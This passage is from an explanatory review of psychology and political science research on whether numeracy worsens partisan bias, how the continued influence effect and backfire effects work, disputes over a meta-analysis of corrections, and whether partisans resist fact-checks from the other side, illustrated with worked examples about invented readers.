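Researchers disagree about how many replications have succeeded. Connor and colleagues counted four successes, one of them by Kahan and Peters themselves with 1,596 people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one success by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. One of the mixed results is Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which Glüer and Spectre (2024) list as a failure in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* Some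 of the confusion arises because researchers use "motivated numeracy" both for the political bias in reading the table and for the claim that numeracy makes the bias worse. When Connor and colleagues say that they reproduced the effect, they mean only the political bias.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed a study to meet Kahan's objections. They tested 2,355 people from a panel that recruits Americans by random sampling, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. They used Kahan's numbers but divided the participants among five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

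People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numerate people did better than others, and their advantage was almost exactly the same whether the answer suited their politics (a coefficient of 0.111) or didn't (0.110). On gun control, the subject Kahan studied, the political gap was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the reverse of Kahan's result, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Only the tax question showed a difference in the same direction as his, and that could also be due to chance.

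This is by far the best test of Kahan's claim that numerate people are more biased, and its results contradict that claim, though not motivated reasoning in general. Stagnaro and colleagues had also asked people beforehand for their position on each subject. Adjusting for those positions reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 points, so people seem to favour their side's answer for reasons beyond their opinion on the question. But one question per subject is a crude measure of what a person already believes, so the remaining 8 points may not all come from motivated reasoning.

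### Checking only the answers one dislikes

Glüer and Spectre argue that even if the numeracy effect were real, Kahan's mechanism wouldn't involve motivated reasoning as he defines it, which is distorting the weight of the evidence. Paul works out the percentages and reads the table correctly. Anna reads it wrongly, but she makes the same mistake that most people make about the skin cream. Politics, they argue, affects only whether Paul and Anna are motivated to check.

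Choosing when to check seems to be a bias in itself, and Hutmacher and colleagues list changes in effort as one form of motivated reasoning. A person who double-checks only unwelcome results will end up with a lopsided set of beliefs even if she does every calculation honestly. But it still matters in practice whether Anna is bending the evidence or only stopped checking too early. Showing her the correct calculation should change her mind in the second case, but might not in the first.

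When Ballarini and Sloman made their students consider a competing interpretation of the figures, the more numerate students were more likely to change their answer. This comes from the same small sample, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the numerate students could have found the right answer at first and hadn't looked for it.

People may check claims selectively for reasons other than what they want to believe, because they also double-check welcome surprises, such as a bank statement showing a million pounds in their account.

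### Changing one's mind by the right amount

Tappin and colleagues object that experiments like Kahan's measure how people judge evidence, when the question is what people end up believing. People can be critical of evidence and still change their beliefs in response to it. In an experiment that Kunda published in 1987, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking coffee to a disease in women, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially after reading it.

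Tappin and colleagues calculated how much each person should have changed their beliefs. In their first study, 501 Americans recruited online rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true, for example that average wages rose during Barack Obama's last four years in office. After each rating, the computer displayed TRUE or FALSE. Participants knew this signal was right two times out of three. They later rated all the statements again.

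A signal of that kind has a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. If a woman thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true, her odds are 3 to 2, and after receiving the signal TRUE, she should raise them to 3 to 1, or 75%. If she answers 80%, her estimate is five points too high.

People who did well on seven reflection puzzles ended up closer to the correct figure. The correlation between puzzle score and distance from that figure was modest (−0.20), and it was weaker when the researchers measured distance as a ratio. In the second study, 1,004 participants estimated how reliable the signals were instead of being told, and the researchers calculated the correct figure for each person from that person's estimate. The correlation was about the same size (−0.18).

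In both studies, reflective people responded more to welcome signals, relative to unwelcome ones, than unreflective people did. This could look like support for Kahan, but in the first study it came from greater accuracy. Unreflective people moved too far on unwelcome signals and not far enough on welcome ones, while reflective people came closer to the correct figure in both cases. Researchers could distinguish this accuracy from bias only because they had a benchmark for the correct response.

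The second study could miss some bias, because if a person's politics led her to underestimate how accurate the signals were, the benchmark would be based on her low estimate and she would appear unbiased. The first study avoids this problem because everyone knew how accurate the signals were. In both studies, though, the signal was a word like TRUE, which has no details for a clever partisan to dispute, unlike a table of figures or a news story. Tappin and colleagues also point out that they avoided the most entrenched subjects, such as gun control, where Kahan would most expect to see the effect.

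### Reasoning and beliefs about science

If people mostly use reasoning skill to stay loyal to their party, Democrats and Republicans who reason better should disagree more on scientific questions generally. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres tested this in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*. They surveyed two samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, on 17 topics that Americans in a pilot survey considered politically divisive. Their measure of sophistication combined the reflection puzzles, willingness to change one's mind in response to evidence, and resistance to finding random sentences profound.

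Counting Democrats and Republicans separately in both samples gives 68 comparisons. More sophisticated people were more likely to hold the scientific view in 40 of them and less likely in 6, and in the other 22 there was no reliable link. These are some of the correlations from the second sample, where a positive figure means that better reasoners were closer to the scientific view:

| Topic | Democrats | Republicans |
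|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Global warming | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| The Big Bang | 0.21 | −0.21 |

Better reasoners in the two parties leaned in opposite directions only on global warming, evolution and the Big Bang, and only in the second sample. Researchers who support Kahan's account have often studied these topics. Evolution and the Big Bang are also religious questions, and people's views on them were more closely linked to religious belief than to party.

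Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres interpret Kahan's account as requiring better reasoning to move Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, which seems too strict. In the first sample, better reasoning was associated with accepting global warming among Democrats (0.30) but not among Republicans (−0.04), so the gap between the parties still widened with reasoning skill. A figure near zero for Republicans is what we would expect if better reasoning moves everyone towards the evidence while party loyalty moves Republicans away from it. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that something political may be weakening the benefit of reasoning among Republicans.

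They then ran two experiments on climate change in which they asked people to evaluate arguments in a partisan way. Sophisticated people didn't become more polarised, and if anything became less so. Across all the topics, knowledge of basic science was the most consistent predictor of scientific beliefs, contrary to what Kahan's pessimism about teaching would suggest.

### Fewer mistakes, but more lopsided ones

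The best evidence for Kahan's view now comes from studies of headlines. In the 31 American experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled, people who did well on the reflection puzzles were much better at telling true headlines from false ones (β = 0.66, 95% interval 0.52 to 0.81), a larger effect than age or party had. They were also more inclined to call any headline false. But whether a headline suited their politics affected their threshold for accepting it more than it affected other people's. The extra effect was 0.16 (0.09 to 0.24), a little over half the size of the average effect.

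One person can be both more accurate and more biased than another, because truth sensitivity and partisan bias are separate quantities. Suppose Anna's friend Clara is also a Democrat and reasons better. Clara's truth sensitivity (d′) is 1.68, twice Anna's. Her thresholds are −0.55 for congenial headlines and +0.55 for uncongenial ones, so her partisan bias is 1.10, compared with Anna's 0.84.

| Headline | Anna calls true | Clara calls true |
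|---|---|---|
| Congenial and true | 80% | 92% |
| Congenial and false | 50% | 39% |
| Uncongenial and true | 50% | 61% |
| Uncongenial and false | 20% | 8% |

Clara does better than Anna on every kind of headline and gets 77% right overall, compared with Anna's 65%, so Anna is more likely to believe a false story about Trump. But Clara's mistakes follow party lines more closely, with about 82% of them favouring the Democrats, compared with 71% of Anna's. Pennycook and Rand were mainly asking who is more likely to believe a false story, while Kahan was mainly asking whose mistakes follow party lines more closely.

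The example also shows how easily a study could miss the extra bias. Both women are about 30 percentage points more likely to call a congenial headline true than an uncongenial one, so a researcher who compared raw percentages would conclude that they were equally partisan. This can't be the only reason for the conflicting results, because Stagnaro and colleagues also used a logistic model, which doesn't compare raw percentages, and still found no extra bias.

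Sultan and colleagues suspect that the studies disagree partly because they measure different abilities, including numeracy, education and intelligence, and treat them as one. They advise caution about their own finding because it is small. The tasks also differ. Readers who can do the sum can get the answer from a table of figures, but a headline gives them little to work out, so they have to rely on what they know about politics. If analytic people follow politics more closely, they may have stronger priors about what each party would do. That would fit Gawronski and colleagues' finding that extra time to think left partisan bias unchanged.

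## Do corrections work less well when the false claim fits a person's views?

So far Anna and Paul have judged stories without help. In practice, somebody often points out that a story is false. If Anna resists the correction, her politics may be the reason. But people also keep believing false claims after a correction when they have no reason to care about them, and researchers have to account for that before they attribute resistance to politics.

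### The warehouse fire

In a 1994 study, Johnson and Seifert gave people a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message implied that somebody had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders there. A later message told some readers that the building had contained no such materials. Everyone then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Many people who had read the correction still blamed the paint or the gas, even when they could remember the correction.

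Psychologists call this the **continued influence effect**, meaning reliance on a false claim that persists after a person has read and understood a correction.

Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the experiment online with 78 Americans. The report had 15 messages, with the paint and gas in the sixth and the correction in the thirteenth. One group never saw the correction, another saw it, and a third saw it and also read that the fire was probably arson. Participants then answered six questions that required them to draw conclusions, such as why the fire had spread so quickly, and coders counted the answers that blamed the paint or gas.

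Both groups that read the correction blamed the paint and gas less often than the group that didn't, and all the groups remembered the other details equally well. But because every participant had read about the paint, the experiment could show that the correction worked, not how much of the false claim's influence remained.

Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, describe the two main explanations of the effect. The first is that people want a complete account of what happened. The paint and gas explain the explosions and fumes, and without them the fire is unexplained, so people go back to the false explanation. This is why Johnson and Seifert's task often includes an alternative such as arson, which usually helps, although Connor Desai and Reimers had too little data to tell whether it helped in their version.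 The second explanation is that people store both the claim and the correction in memory. The claim comes to mind automatically because it is familiar, but remembering that it was wrong takes effort and sometimes fails.

Neither explanation depends on what a person wants to believe or which group they are loyal to. If Anna keeps using the court story after reading a correction, she would probably do so to some extent whatever her politics, so the question is whether her politics make her use it more.

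### What a correction removes and what it leaves

A complete correction experiment has three groups: people who never see the false claim, people who see only the claim, and people who see the claim and then a correction. Two comparisons between these groups measure different things.

correction effect = (average belief with the claim only − average belief after the correction) / SD

persistence effect = (average belief after the correction − average belief of people who never saw the claim) / SD

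The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual answers vary. Researchers divide by it to compare studies that used different scales, and they write the result as d.

Many experiments use a simpler design, in which people rate a claim, read a correction and rate the claim again. This measures the correction effect but not the persistence effect, because people don't rate the claim before they first see it. The type of question also matters. *Would I lie to you?*, a British study of political misinformation, notes that people whose stated belief has fallen may still rely on the claim when they answer indirect questions like those about the fire.

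Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, combined 52 samples with 6,878 people. Corrections had large effects, from 1.14 to 1.33, but the false claims also continued to influence people after correction, with large effects from 0.75 to 1.06. False claims persisted more when people had thought up reasons to support them.

Corrections seem to work less well for political claims. Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, pooled 30 studies of political fact-checks with 20,963 people and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. This means that about 61% of people who read a fact-check end up with a more accurate belief than the average person who hasn't read one, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect was smaller for statements made in election campaigns. People's existing beliefs, ideology and political knowledge also weakened it substantially, and Walter and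 colleagues concluded that fact-checks are much better at strengthening what people already think than at changing it.

Political misinformation may not always be harder to correct than health misinformation. A meta-analysis of 65 studies, which PsyPost described in 2018, found that it was, but *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, reports mixed findings on that comparison.

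### When zero means half

In 2023 Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections on scientific subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation were "on average, not successful". After they fixed some errors in their data, the average effect was 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result is an artefact. Chan and Albarracín counted correction effects as positive numbers and persistence effects as negative ones, then averaged them together.

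Suppose people who have never heard the false claim that paint caused the fire rate it at 20 out of 100, people who have read the claim but no correction rate it at 40, and the standard deviation of the ratings is 25. The table shows four possible results of a correction.

| What the correction does | Belief after the correction | Correction effect | Persistence effect | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
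| Makes matters worse | 45 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Nothing | 40 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Removes half the false claim's influence | 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Removes all of it | 20 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

A pooled average of zero means that the correction removed as much of the false claim's influence as it left, not that it had no effect. Chan and Albarracín describe a negative average as a sign of backfiring, but in this example a correction that does nothing scores −0.4. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares the method to concluding that a diet failed because the five pounds a person lost cancel out the five pounds she still hoped to lose.

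When Chan and Albarracín separated the two effects, the correction effect was 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50) and the persistence effect was 0.34 (0.12 to 0.55), both clearly different from zero. Simmons got 0.48 and 0.39 from the same data with a slightly different statistical model, but he warns against quoting any of these averages because the underlying studies differ so much. *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* (Hu, Lu and Yang, 2025) reproduced the null result from the original data, but the result became significant under other methods of analysis.

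Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend the pooling in a published reply. Only 28% of the experiments reported both effects, so using either one alone would have meant discarding many studies. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish corrections that fail, and that those who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little persisted. The combined data looked more balanced. By "debunking" they meant getting rid of a false belief completely, not just weakening it. In an earlier response to Simmons, they said that nobody should take their average to mean that corrections don't work.

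The point about unpublished failures is a good reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high. It is a weaker reason for pooling, because an average is no easier to interpret when two biases happen to offset each other. Some readers did misinterpret the average. Of 52 papers that cited the meta-analysis, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that took it to show that corrections of scientific misinformation do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín reread the same 52 and counted six.

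The two sides largely agree on the facts. Briony Swire-Thompson, who wrote the objection with Butler, and Albarracín both co-authored the consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues. It says that debunking reduces misperceptions without eliminating them.

The separate figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of a false claim's influence a correction removes. If the total influence is the part removed plus the part left, corrections of scientific misinformation removed a little over half of it (0.39 out of 0.73). The figures from 2017 imply a share between a half and two-thirds. The estimate is crude because the two parts come from different experiments. But it suggests that the much smaller correction effect for science may reflect how little influence the false claims had in those studies, rather than people being especially stubborn about science.

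Chan and Albarracín also reported that corrections worked less well on politically polarised subjects, which is more relevant to Anna's case. They made this comparison with the pooled measure, so it should be read with some caution. If researchers had measured persistence more often on polarised subjects, those subjects could look harder to correct even if corrections worked just as well on them, unless the analysis allowed for that difference.

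### Three patterns that look alike

People who say that corrections work less well on partisans may mean that the two sides start with different beliefs, that they change their beliefs by different amounts, or that they move in opposite directions, so that the correction makes one side more wrong.

The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, wrote down an equation that separates these patterns. Leaving out a term for political knowledge, it is:

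Y = β0 + β1 × Correction + β2 × Ideology + β3 × Correction × Ideology

Y is how strongly a person agrees with the false claim on a scale from 1 to 5. Correction is 1 if she read the correction and 0 if she didn't. Ideology runs from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative). β2 measures how much conservatives and liberals differ without a correction, and β3 measures how much the effect of the correction depends on ideology. The correction's effect on a person is β1 + β3 × Ideology. If this is negative, the correction worked on her, and if it is positive, it backfired.

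Suppose a false claim suits conservatives, with β0 = 3 and β2 = 0.3. These invented values of β1 and β3 produce the three patterns:

| Pattern | β1 | β3 | Strong conservative | Strong liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting points only | −0.6 | 0 | 3.9 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Different amounts of change | −0.6 | 0.1 | 3.9 → 3.6 | 2.1 → 1.2 |
| Opposite directions | −0.3 | 0.2 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 2.1 → 1.2 |

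In every row, conservatives believe the false claim more than liberals do after the correction, even in the top row, where the correction works equally well on everybody. So a survey showing that Republicans still believe something long after fact-checkers refuted it isn't enough to identify which pattern produced the gap.

### The backfire effect

Nyhan and Reifler expected all three patterns, including the last. In their account, a person who reads an unwelcome correction argues against it in her head, calling up reasons for her original belief. If she argues hard enough, she may finish with more of those reasons in mind than she had at the start, and so believe the false claim more firmly. They named this a **backfire effect**. They did not expect it every time, and thought people would eventually accept unwelcome evidence if it was clear and plentiful enough.

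In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read an invented news story about a real campaign speech. In the speech, George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. Some students' version also described the Duelfer Report, the official American account, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons and no active programme to make them just before the invasion. All the students then rated how far they agreed that Iraq had had the weapons but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

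Among conservatives, 64% of those who had read the correction agreed with the false claim, compared with 32% of those who had not. The result became famous, and for some years many people took it to mean that correcting partisans was futile or even counterproductive.

Only about a quarter of the students, roughly 33 people, were right of centre, so the doubling depends on about five of them answering differently. The wording of the statement may also have played a part. A conservative who was sure that Iraq had weapons, and then learned that investigators had found none, might reasonably conclude that Saddam had hidden them. She would then agree more strongly with the statement because she had accepted the new information rather than rejected it.

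The backfire effect was uneven even within Nyhan and Reifler's own work. When they tested the Iraq claim again in 2006, conservatives were more willing to accept the correction. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people abandon a belief more easily once the press and the public widely regard it as discredited. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue did backfire among the most conservative students. Liberals who read that Bush had not banned stem cell research tended to ignore the correction, which is resistance rather than backfire.

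In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale, running five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 topics where a backfire seemed possible, including the weapons in Iraq. They found no correction that reliably produced one. In a conference paper, Vidigal and Jerit use the Iraq results as an example of how confusing this literature is, since researchers have found both that corrections work and that they don't on the same question.

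A backfire could also happen without any political motive. A correction usually has to repeat the false claim, and people tend to think familiar statements are true. So somebody who first hears of a rumour from its correction might come to believe the rumour. Prike and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,156 people. In one invented news report, a football club leaves its star player out of an important match. Some readers learned from the club's chairman that the reason was not a failed drug test, although no one had mentioned one before.

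These readers did not rely on the idea of a failed test more than people who had read nothing about one, either immediately or a week later. The third experiment used stories chosen to make readers suspicious of the correction, and there the evidence of a backfire was mixed. Politics were not involved, but partisans are often suspicious of fact-checkers, so a backfire may still occur among readers who think the person issuing the denial has something to hide. Backfires are rare on the evidence so far.

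### Do partisans move less?

It is harder to say whether partisans change their minds less than other people when a correction is unwelcome. The most direct tests come from overlapping teams of psychologists in Australia and the United States, and the results conflict.

Ecker and Ang (2019), in *Political Attitudes and the Processing of Misinformation Corrections*, gave Australians invented stories accusing left-wing and right-wing politicians of misconduct, then withdrew the accusations. Party loyalty affected how well the corrections worked, but mainly when the accusation was that politicians from a certain party were more likely to misbehave, rather than that a single politician had done so. The effect was also clearer for accusations that suited conservatives.

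The difference between general and specific claims makes sense, because Anna can accept that one Republican senator didn't take a bribe and still think that Republicans are corrupt. If she accepts that Republicans are no more corrupt than Democrats, she has to change her opinion of the party. An earlier experiment by Ecker and others tested a specific claim related to racial prejudice. Australians read that police suspected Aboriginal men of robbing a liquor store, and later read that police no longer suspected them. Prejudiced readers referred to the robbers' supposed race more often than other readers, with or without the correction. But the correction reduced these references by about the same amount in both groups, as in the top row of the table above.

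In *Corrections of Political Misinformation*, Ecker, Sze and Andreotta (2020) tested Americans and found no evidence that party loyalty affected how well corrections worked. Neither their sample nor Ecker and Ang's sample of undergraduates was representative of its country, so the results may differ because of the countries, the participants or chance.

*Does truth matter to voters?* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018) used real statements by Bill Shorten and Malcolm Turnbull, then the leaders of Australia's Labor and Liberal parties. Shorten had claimed, for example, that nine out of ten Australians spent more than 90 minutes a day commuting, when fewer than two in ten did. The 370 participants rated a politician's statements from 0 to 10, read a short fact-check of each one and rated them again.

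Left-wing participants at first believed Shorten's false statements much more than Turnbull's. After the fact-checks, their belief in both was about equally low, so it had fallen further for their own side's false statements. Right-wing participants at first believed both men's false statements about equally, and the corrections worked just as well on them.

Aird and colleagues point out that this is the reverse of what motivated reasoning predicts. But part of the larger fall is arithmetic, because people who start higher have further to fall. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, the same correction lowered Anna's estimate by 30 points and Paul's by only 14. The stronger evidence against motivated reasoning in the Australian data is that belief in both groups of statements ended up at the same level. If readers had resisted corrections of their own side, their belief in its statements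 would have stayed higher.

The evidence from an American study is less clear. In November 2015, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, showed people four true statements that Donald Trump had made in his campaign and four false ones, such as that vaccines cause autism. Half of the participants saw the statements without his name. Adding the name made Republicans who supported him believe the statements more and Democrats believe them less, which widened the existing gap between the two groups.

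Swire and colleagues then corrected each false statement briefly, citing a non-partisan source. Belief in the statements fell substantially among Democrats, Trump's supporters and other Republicans, and the researchers saw no backfire in any group. Trump's supporters still believed the false statements more than the others did. The researchers say this may be because Trump's supporters believed the statements more to begin with or because they were less willing to accept the corrections.

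Comparing how far belief fell in each group can't show whether one group gave the correction too little weight. Anna gave it half the weight it deserved, and her estimate fell by 13 points. Paul gave it full weight, and his fell by 14. A researcher who compared the two falls would find them almost equal and might wrongly conclude that neither reader was biased.

A smaller change in belief can also be mistaken for bias. Somebody who is 95% sure of a false claim should still be about 83% sure after the correction that took Anna from 80% to 50%. She moves less than half as far as Anna, but she has given the correction the right weight. People like her, or people who distrust fact-checkers, could partly explain Walter and colleagues' finding that existing beliefs weaken the effect of fact-checks.

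In all of these studies, participants read a flat statement that a claim was false and rated the claim again minutes later. In the American study, they also saw a reminder of their first rating. Some may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want, which would make corrections look more effective and partisans look more alike than they are.

In nearly every study, partisans hold different beliefs before they see a correction. Corrections may plausibly shift those beliefs by different amounts when the claim is a general one about a party or concerns one of the polarised subjects in the meta-analyses, but several careful experiments have not found this difference. There is now very little evidence that corrections commonly move partisans in opposite directions.

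Most studies of fact-checking are American, but corrections reduce false beliefs elsewhere too. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study in which fact-checks worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

### How long a correction lasts

Swire and colleagues asked some participants to rate Trump's statements again a week later instead of immediately. By then, these participants had partly gone back to believing the false statements and partly forgotten that the true ones were true.

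The way partisans forgot corrections looks more like ordinary forgetting, in which people remember reading something about a statement but not the verdict, than like motivated forgetting. If they had forgotten because they wanted to, Trump's supporters should have forgotten the corrections of his false statements but remembered the confirmations of his true ones. But a week later, they were less likely to believe his true statements when his name was on them than when it wasn't, and Democrats were more inclined than before to think his false statements were true. This pattern also fits the explanation of the continued influence effect in which a familiar claim comes to mind more easily than its correction.

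In the largest test of how long corrections last, Coppock and colleagues (2023) ran eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 American election and questioned them again later. They first reported that 66% of a fact-check's initial effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. Those figures were wrong, and in *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, Coppock corrects them to 48.9% and 34.3%. The interval for the estimate at more than two weeks runs from −7% to 76%, so the data don't show that any of the effect remained.

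If a correction took Anna from 80% to 50%, then on these averages she would be back to about 65% within a week. But some corrections lasted longer than others. The researchers followed six false claims for more than two weeks. The correction of the claim that Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children from their parents kept almost all of its effect, while for the other five claims the remaining effect was indistinguishable from zero. Those five corrections may have faded for different reasons, and six claims are too few to show why one correction lasted.

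Most studies of whether partisans resist corrections measure belief within minutes, before the effect of the correction has faded. A difference between partisans could appear later, for example if Anna's friends keep posting the court story and nobody repeats the correction. This could happen even if partisans forget corrections no faster than other people, because they would keep hearing different things.

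### Changed beliefs and unchanged votes

After the corrections, Trump's supporters knew that several of his statements were false, but they were hardly less likely to vote for him. The size of a supporter's change in belief was unrelated to any change in their feelings about him or intention to vote for him. Swire and colleagues suggest that his supporters valued other qualities more than accuracy.

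This may be why people resist corrections of a politician's statements so little. Trump's supporters could accept that vaccines don't cause autism without giving up anything that mattered to them politically, because they could go on supporting him. The cost of the Iraq war and the safety of vaccines, both subjects of Trump's statements, were probably not yet marks of group loyalty in 2015. On subjects that were, people might resist corrections more, as Kahan would expect.

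Another explanation is that each participant saw four true statements as well as four false ones, so Trump may have seemed no less accurate than people expected. Aird and colleagues tested this in Australia by showing half of their participants four false statements and four true ones from the same politician, and the other half four false statements and only one true one.

Support for the politician did not change when the numbers of true and false statements were equal. It fell when false statements outnumbered true ones four to one, whether or not he belonged to the participant's own side. The researchers' analysis suggests that people who came to see him as less accurate also came to like him less, and that this affected their willingness to vote for him.

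Swire and others repeated the experiment in the United States with statements by Trump and Bernie Sanders. When most of the statements were false, the average feeling towards the politician fell from 45 to 43 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a fall from 48 to 39 in the Australian study. Aird and colleagues suggest that American politics is more polarised, and that many participants already disliked the other side's politician so much that their ratings had little room to fall. Voting is also compulsory in Australia, and they note that where it isn't, a disappointed supporter might stay at home instead of switching sides.

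Corrections also do little to improve people's feelings towards the subjects of false claims. In the 2020 experiments, fact-checking a false claim about a politician or institution improved feelings towards them by 0.80 points out of 100, according to Coppock's errata. This is about four times the figure in the original article, but fact-checks still changed beliefs roughly thirteen times as much as feelings. A correction can persuade Anna that no court has removed Trump from office, at least for a week or so, without making her think any better of him.

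## Does it matter who makes the correction and how it is put?

If Anna holds on to the court story out of loyalty to her side, a correction from a fellow Democrat should work better than the same correction from a Republican. Making the story less painful to give up should also help, and researchers have tried both approaches.

A Democrat would persuade Anna more easily whether she is loyal to her side or merely distrusts Republicans, so changing who makes the correction is a weaker test of which is true than making the story less painful to give up. Making it less painful doesn't change the evidence, so there would be no reason to expect it to help if she merely distrusts Republicans.

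### Corrections from the other side

Nieman Lab, a website about journalism, describes three experiments in which the psychologist Diego Reinero and colleagues showed 1,217 people false tweets. Participants rated how much they believed a tweet, saw someone else's tweet correcting it, and then rated the first tweet again. The researchers varied who appeared to have written each tweet.

| Authors of the partisan tweets | Average fall in belief after the correction (out of 100) | Effect of party compared with effect of the correction |
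|---|---|---|
| Famous politicians, such as Barack Obama and Ted Cruz | 3.7 points | about 12 times as large |
| Little-known party figures | 9.3 points | about 3 times as large |
| Ordinary Twitter users | 5.9 points | about 5 times as large |

The last column compares the effect of the correction with the effect of party, meaning how much more people believed a false tweet when it came from their own side. In *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks*, Duke, one of the researchers, stresses that the two parties remained far apart even after people had changed their minds. But that comparison sets a difference in starting points, built up over years of trusting one party, against the effect of a single corrective tweet, so it doesn't show that people resisted the corrections.

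The better evidence for the identity account is that the corrector's party mattered. Corrections from an opponent were 52% more likely than others to strengthen a person's belief in the false tweet. In the experiment with ordinary Twitter users, people's own side persuaded them most, neutral accounts less, and opponents least. Corrections from a person's own side were less likely to backfire among people with extreme views than among moderates, as one would expect if loyalty matters.

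With the famous politicians, corrections from opponents were 93% more likely to backfire, but that figure is hard to interpret because the corrector always belonged to the opposite party from whoever posted the false tweet. Opponents therefore corrected only claims made by the participant's own side, and participants who came to believe a claim more strongly may have been defending it rather than rejecting the messenger. The researchers had expected these corrections to backfire on average, but belief fell slightly.

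### How a correction can help on average and still "backfire"

Across the three experiments, about half of the responses moved towards the truth after a correction, a quarter didn't move, and a quarter moved the wrong way. The average can still improve when this happens. If 50 people in 100 lower their rating of a false claim by 16 points, 25 keep it and 25 raise it by 8, the average falls by 6 points. Most of the research on backfire compares group averages, so this correction would count as a success.

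It is less clear that the correction caused people to move the wrong way. Anyone who rates the same claim twice on a 100-point scale may say 70 the first time and 74 the second for no particular reason. If the correction has only a small effect, this random variation will hide it in many people.

This could explain why opponents seem to cause more backfires. Suppose that a correction from a person's own side lowers everyone's belief by 7.5 points, that one from an opponent lowers it by 4.5, and that random wobble in people's ratings gives the measured change a standard deviation of 9 points. About 20% of the people corrected by their own side, and about 31% of those corrected by an opponent, would then report more belief after the correction than before. Opponents would appear to cause roughly 50% more backfires, even though every correction lowered the belief of everyone who read it.

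The numbers in this example are invented, and Reinero and colleagues may well have found some real backfires. To tell how many, researchers would need a group that rated each claim twice with no correction in between, and Nieman Lab's account doesn't mention one. The experiments do support the more modest conclusion that an opponent's correction tends to work less well.

### When the opponent is a fact-checker

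Even that may be true mainly of politicians and their supporters. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, invented two fact-checkers. They described the Blue Fact-Checker as leaning liberal and often calling conservative politicians' statements false, and the Red Fact-Checker as the reverse. Each of the 216 American participants rated twelve headlines, six of them false. One group saw warnings from Blue on the false headlines, one saw the same warnings from Red, and one saw no warnings. These are the average ratings of the false headlines, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate):

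| False headline | No warning | Warning from own side's checker | Warning from other side's checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Uncongenial | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

On congenial headlines, where loyalty should most weaken a correction, both sides' fact-checkers lowered belief by about a quarter of the scale, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. On uncongenial headlines, only the other side's fact-checker made a clear difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that people found it more objective because it was criticising its own side. This makes sense without any appeal to identity, since a conservative who hears a liberal fact-checker call a pro-liberal story false has good reason to think the story is false.

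Other research on such "unlikely sources" has had mixed results. Lee and colleagues note that Berinsky found them more persuasive than likely ones in correcting political rumours. But when Swire and colleagues attributed corrections of Trump's statements to Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan website, the source made little difference except to Republicans who didn't support him.

The participants in Lee and colleagues' study saw the warning along with the headline and rated the headline once. Reinero's participants had already committed to an answer, which may be one reason they changed it so little. A single rating also can't show whether the warning backfired for any individual. With only about 70 people in each group, a moderate advantage for one's own side could have gone undetected.

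Meta has stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States, citing concerns about political bias. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a reputation for bias doesn't stop warnings from working. But participants had only just encountered the Red and Blue Fact-Checkers and had no grudge against them, whereas people may have resented real fact-checkers for years.

The British study *Would I lie to you?* tested whether loyalty to the politician who made a false claim, based on party or position on Brexit, affects how people respond to a correction. It used real statements by four members of parliament, one supporter and one opponent of Brexit from each of the Labour and Conservative parties. The 470 participants lowered their belief in the false statements after a fact-check, whether or not the politician shared their party or their position on Brexit. Brexit loyalties affected which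 false statements people believed only when short biographies drew attention to the politicians' positions, and even then the fact-checks worked on both sides. The statements were not especially inflammatory, though. One concerned the number of helicopters flying over London, and few participants are likely to have had their standing among friends at stake.

### What one's own side calls misleading

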